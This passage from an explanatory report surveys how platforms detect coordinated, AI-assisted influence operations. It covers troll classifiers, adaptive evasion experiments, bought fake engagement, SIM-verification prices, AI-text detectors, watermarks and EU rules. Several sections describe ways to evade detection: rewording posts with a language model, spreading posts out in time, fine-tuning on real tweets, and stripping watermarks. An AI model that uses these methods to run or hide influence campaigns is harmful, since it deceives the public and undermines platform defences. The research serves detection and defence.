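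The software has to allow for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, score each pair of channels on the messaging service Telegram by:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matching pairs score 0.05, while two fake channels with 50 posts each and 20 matching pairs score 0.4. Without this adjustment, large news channels ranked above the fake ones, because outlets that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

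This calculation does not depend on whether an aligned model, an uncensored one or a person wrote the posts. If fifty accounts comment on the same council announcements within the same hour every week, the pattern is the same in each case. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 13.7% showed at least one sign of a hidden common operator, such as duplicate posts or numbered versions of the same name.

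Signs of coordination don't prove deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that some coordinated patterns have nothing to do with manipulation. For example, many football fans post at the same time when their team scores.

### Recognising trolls by what they do

A platform can also judge a single account by how it behaves. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (*Beyond Content*, 2026) studied 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, along with about 12,000 ordinary users. They turned each user's history into a sequence of actions, such as starting a thread, commenting on one or replying to someone, and recorded how others had recently responded to that user. From this they estimated how likely each user was to take each action in each situation, then trained a classifier to identify the trolls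 using only these estimates and none of the text.

The table compares the best behavioural method with a classifier that used only the text. The scores are macro-F1, which combines how many trolls a method finds with how often the accounts it flags are trolls, and gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight.

| Actions available | Behaviour | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| First 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
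| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

Behaviour has its largest advantage for detecting trolls when they first start posting, while a platform can still prevent most of the harm. Trolls often began by starting several threads in a row, whereas new users more often replied to other people. Trolls were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute and more than three times as likely to go silent for over three days.

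However, people ran these accounts between 2015 and 2018, and an AI agent may behave differently. The labels also came from Reddit, so the classifier may have learned to find the kind of troll Reddit could already catch. It consistently missed three accounts that mostly replied to others. Schneider and colleagues also simulated trolls who take over genuine accounts. When half of an account's history came from its real owner, behaviour identified trolls no better than text did.

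### When operators vary their behaviour

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) simulated operators who try to avoid detection. Their agents chose the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. A detector trained on 12 real Twitter campaigns missed 43% of the agents that had learned to adapt. After the researchers trained a detector against such agents, from the easiest to the hardest, it missed 15%. New agents trained to evade this second detector escaped 18–23% of the time.

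Evading detection can reduce an operator's audience. Agents trained only to attract reactions learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, which made them easier to detect because past campaigns had done the same. Agents that learned to evade detection from the start waited longer, retweeted less, and gained few extra reactions. But agents that first learned to attract reactions kept much of that advantage when they later learned to evade detection, so reach and secrecy conflict only partly. A model predicted the reactions, so real audiences might respond differently.

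Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data from 2025, hiding 5 to 20 fake channels among up to 195 real ones. The table shows how well different signals separated the two. A score of 1 means every fake channel looked more suspicious than every real one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Careless campaign | Campaign that hides the signal |
|---|---|---|
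| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 after rewording |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when spread over six hours |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 with one vague post a day instead of four |

Shared links were also a perfect signal until the campaign stopped using them. Rewording text with a language model takes almost no effort, and there is little reason for the model to refuse, because rewording is one of the most ordinary requests it receives. Language models therefore weaken the simplest platform defences, and alignment does little to prevent this.

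Similarity of meaning is harder to hide. The detector identified channels in even the quiet campaigns much better than chance, but not well enough for practical use. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake, and catching 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of real ones. The detector also wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones.

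False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because most accounts are genuine. The improved detector from Tian and Rizoiu wrongly flagged 10% of genuine accounts. If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts belonged to an operation, the detector would catch 850 of them but also flag 9,900 genuine accounts, so 92% of its alarms would be wrong. A platform can't ban people based on these alarms, but it can use them to choose which accounts to investigate.

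To avoid detection, a campaign can cut each account's output from four posts a day to one, but it then needs four times as many accounts to publish the same amount, and each extra account is another chance to make a mistake.

Nobody yet knows how accurate these methods are on real AI-run accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (June 2026) reported that no public dataset of confirmed, hand-labelled examples existed.

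### A test bot on eight platforms

In the summer of 2024, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested whether platforms enforced their bot policies (*Social Media Bot Policies*, 2024). They wrote a program that logged in through an ordinary web browser and published posts made with OpenAI's models. It eventually succeeded on all eight platforms they tried: X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. By the end of July, the platforms had not removed or labelled any of the posts.

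Facebook and Instagram each suspended the researchers' first three accounts but not the fourth. Threads suspended the accounts linked to Instagram and later asked for a phone number. TikTok repeatedly showed CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, but the researchers avoided most of them by waiting an hour or two between logins. The other four platforms did little or nothing to stop the researchers.

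Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that all the platforms failed to stop their bots, but this is a harsh reading of the results. They created the accounts by hand, and most posts consisted of the word "test". On Reddit, the bot posted in a private forum and broke no rule. For ethical reasons it never contacted other users, so there was no coordination to detect and nobody to report it. The study shows that a single bot that contacts nobody can post on these platforms, but not that a network of bots could run a campaign.

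### Buying fake engagement

A larger test the following year used networks of fake accounts that were already active. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 posts between September and November 2025. They did the work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which has run such tests since 2019. The researchers traced the engagement to 30,011 fake accounts and later checked how much of it remained. They also tried to register accounts automatically.

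| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Automatic registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | Failed, because it needs a mobile app |
| X | 82% | 43% | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA to solve |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | Worked without a CAPTCHA |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Accounts suspended at once |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | Accounts suspended at once |
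| Instagram | 22% | 84% | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA to solve |
| TikTok | 4% | Conflicting figures | Worked without a CAPTCHA |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024, but five weeks is a long time in an election campaign. Removing an account also doesn't always remove its activity. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted almost all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place.

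The accounts were mostly simple spam bots working on harmless posts, so the results may not apply to careful political operators. In the same report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found that newer ones write fitting comments under posts by journalists and influencers instead of mainly boosting one another, which makes them harder to find by looking for closed networks.

Reporting fake accounts had mixed results. No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported. But TikTok removed 78.9% of the 735 accounts that Democracy Reporting International found posing as parties or candidates in five elections. Impersonating a politician is easier to prove than selling likes, which may explain the difference.

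The researchers also bought accounts that were ready to run advertisements. For €130, their campaigns received 206,234 views, though only 200 likes. Influence operations often struggle to find an audience, but these campaigns reached one by buying advertisements from the platforms. Checks on advertisers may therefore do more to limit reach than a model's refusal to write the advertisement.

### What a fake account costs

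Most platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone number. Companies with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index of the daily prices these companies charge for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

In the year to July 2025, buying verification for a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts,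 one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

Before 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so an operator needs local numbers to avoid looking foreign. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without looking foreign.

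At these prices, a thousand X accounts cost about $100. If each publishes 100 posts, the text costs about $12,000 at the prices in the worked example of Musser's cost model, where a worker reviews every draft. Without review, at a tenth of a cent per draft, the text costs about $100, the same as the accounts. But a verification code buys only an empty account. The argument that accounts cost more than content applies to accounts with a history and followers, which take months of work that the operator loses if the platform removes them.

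Account prices also allow a rough comparison between platform enforcement and safeguards at the model and its provider. In Musser's example, refusals and monitoring could add at most 1.4 cents to the cost of each post, because beyond that the operator would switch to an open model. A platform adds the same amount if it removes each ten-cent account after about seven posts, and the operator can't avoid that cost by changing models. If the open model is 98% as good as the closed one, refusals and monitoring can add only a quarter of a cent, which the platform can match by removing each account after 40 posts. At the Japanese price of $4.93 per account, the platform could allow about 350 posts before removal and still add 1.4 cents to each.

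Governments can raise it further. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registration on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but they kept selling numbers from other countries. A rule in one country therefore works best where an account's origin is visible.

### Detecting AI-written text

If platforms could recognise AI-written posts, they could look more closely at the accounts that publish them. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko tested detection on 505,159 generated posts about 11 controversial topics in *When Detection Fails* (2025). They used four models from OpenAI and Meta, then fine-tuned each on up to 2,000 real tweets to make it sound more like an ordinary user. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26.

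The commercial detector GPTZero was 94.5% accurate at telling human tweets from posts by the original GPT-4o. When the posts came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. None of the four ready-made detectors exceeded 61% accuracy on any fine-tuned model. People did no better, with an accuracy of 53.9%.

Detectors learn the patterns of particular models, such as GPT-4o's frequent use of emojis, and fine-tuning removes many of those patterns. A detector trained on the exact fine-tuned model still reached 71.6%, but defenders will rarely have an operator's private model. Detectors trained on closely related models did worse.

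Even a perfect detector of AI-written posts could not identify which posts are abusive. Dawkins and colleagues note that people use AI to write clearly in a language they don't speak well. A platform that punished all AI-written posts would silence some of these people and miss a troll farm that pays human writers.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In a common method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can later count the favoured words.

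A watermark that makes a model favour certain words provides very little evidence about whether the model wrote a short post. If the model picks a favoured word 70% of the time, a 200-word article would contain about 140 of them, compared with about 100 in ordinary writing, and a difference that large almost never happens by chance. A 20-word comment would contain about 14 instead of 10, but roughly one in 17 human-written comments of that length would also contain at least 14.

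Watermarking is less reliable for open-weight models. Whoever runs such a model controls how it chooses words, so they can turn off a watermark added at that stage (*OpenStamp*, 2026). Developers can build the watermark into the weights instead, but fine-tuning weakens it. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text, the best method detected 60–66% of watermarked texts and an older one detected 17–19%. Models that people have already downloaded without a watermark won't have one unless the user adds it.

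Editing text can remove the watermark that shows a model wrote it. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that its watermark becomes harder to detect as people change more of the words. An operator can also have a second model, which doesn't watermark its output, reword the text.

Provenance labels record where a file came from. TikTok reads Content Credentials, a standard that attaches this information to images and videos, and uses it to label AI-made content automatically. Copied text has no such record, and a new recording of an image doesn't include the original's. In the Notre Dame test, TikTok did not label a screen recording of a realistic AI-made scene.

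The law now supports labelling, but with a large exception. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU's AI Act would require labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, the duty applies only when nobody has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. Honest publishers will probably comply, but an operator who already lies about who wrote a post has no reason to add a truthful label.

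### What platforms publish about removals

The major platforms publish too little for outsiders to judge their enforcement. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, this is what they were reporting at the end of 2025:

- **Meta** gave the number of fake accounts removed from Facebook, but no equivalent for Instagram.
- **X** had published nothing that year, and its latest report covered 2024.
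- **TikTok** gave the number of accounts removed and described individual covert influence operations.
- **YouTube** gave the number of channels removed for spam, misleading content or scams.

TikTok was the most open of the four platforms and the only one to discuss the results with the researchers, yet it removed the smallest share of fake accounts. It deleted the fake engagement only on posts the researchers showed it.

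A count of removed fake accounts is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many remain. If a platform removes twice as many as last year, it may have become better at finding them, or operators may have created twice as many. This problem doesn't arise in tests where outsiders know which accounts are fake.

### Who is responsible

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes accountability as ambiguously divided between developers, platforms and users. Platforms have mostly extended their old rules to AI-written posts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that platforms usually treat these posts like any others, which makes the person who publishes them responsible.

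In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, mainly through usage rules and investigations. This fits the evidence on ordinary influence operations, where account bans have achieved more than model refusals. But the change also left OpenAI with one less reason to measure how persuasive its models are before releasing them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires these providers to manage such risks.

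These duties mainly cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, needed about 7 × 10²³, or 7% of the threshold. The small models that CopyCop probably used are therefore well below the threshold, but they write propaganda well enough.

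The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake or automated accounts, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits. The Act doesn't set a removal rate or make every misleading post illegal. Two years after it began to apply to the largest platforms, Instagram removed 22% of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's test, so these duties alone evidently don't ensure strong enforcement.

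### Moderation cuts and private channels

Some platforms have cut back their moderation, which is one objection to relying on them. X dismissed many of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme. Yet X removed 82% of the fake accounts in late 2025, more than any other Western platform tested. Fact-checkers judge whether claims are true, whereas software does much of the work of finding fake accounts, so a platform can cut fact-checking and still get better at finding fake accounts. X removed only 2.5% of the accounts that the researchers reported, and handling reports may depend more on staff.

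Operators can also move to a platform that enforces less. Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on removals, according to Antonakaki and Ioannidis. Rybar's main Telegram channel shows that an operation could keep a large audience without an account on X or Facebook.

Private messages and websites are a more serious gap. WhatsApp can count the messages an account sends but can't read them because they are encrypted. Facebook can block links to a fake news site but can't take the site down. The Russian operators who tricked schools in Peru used email, and the fake dating agency in Cambodia used private chats.

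When fraud takes place in private messages, the model's provider may be the only company that can read the text. The Cambodian scammers pasted their victims' messages into ChatGPT for translation, which gave OpenAI evidence that no social network had. Refusals and provider monitoring are therefore more useful against private fraud than against public comments, as long as the scammers use a closed model. If they translate with an open-weight model on their own computer, often only the victim can notice the fraud.
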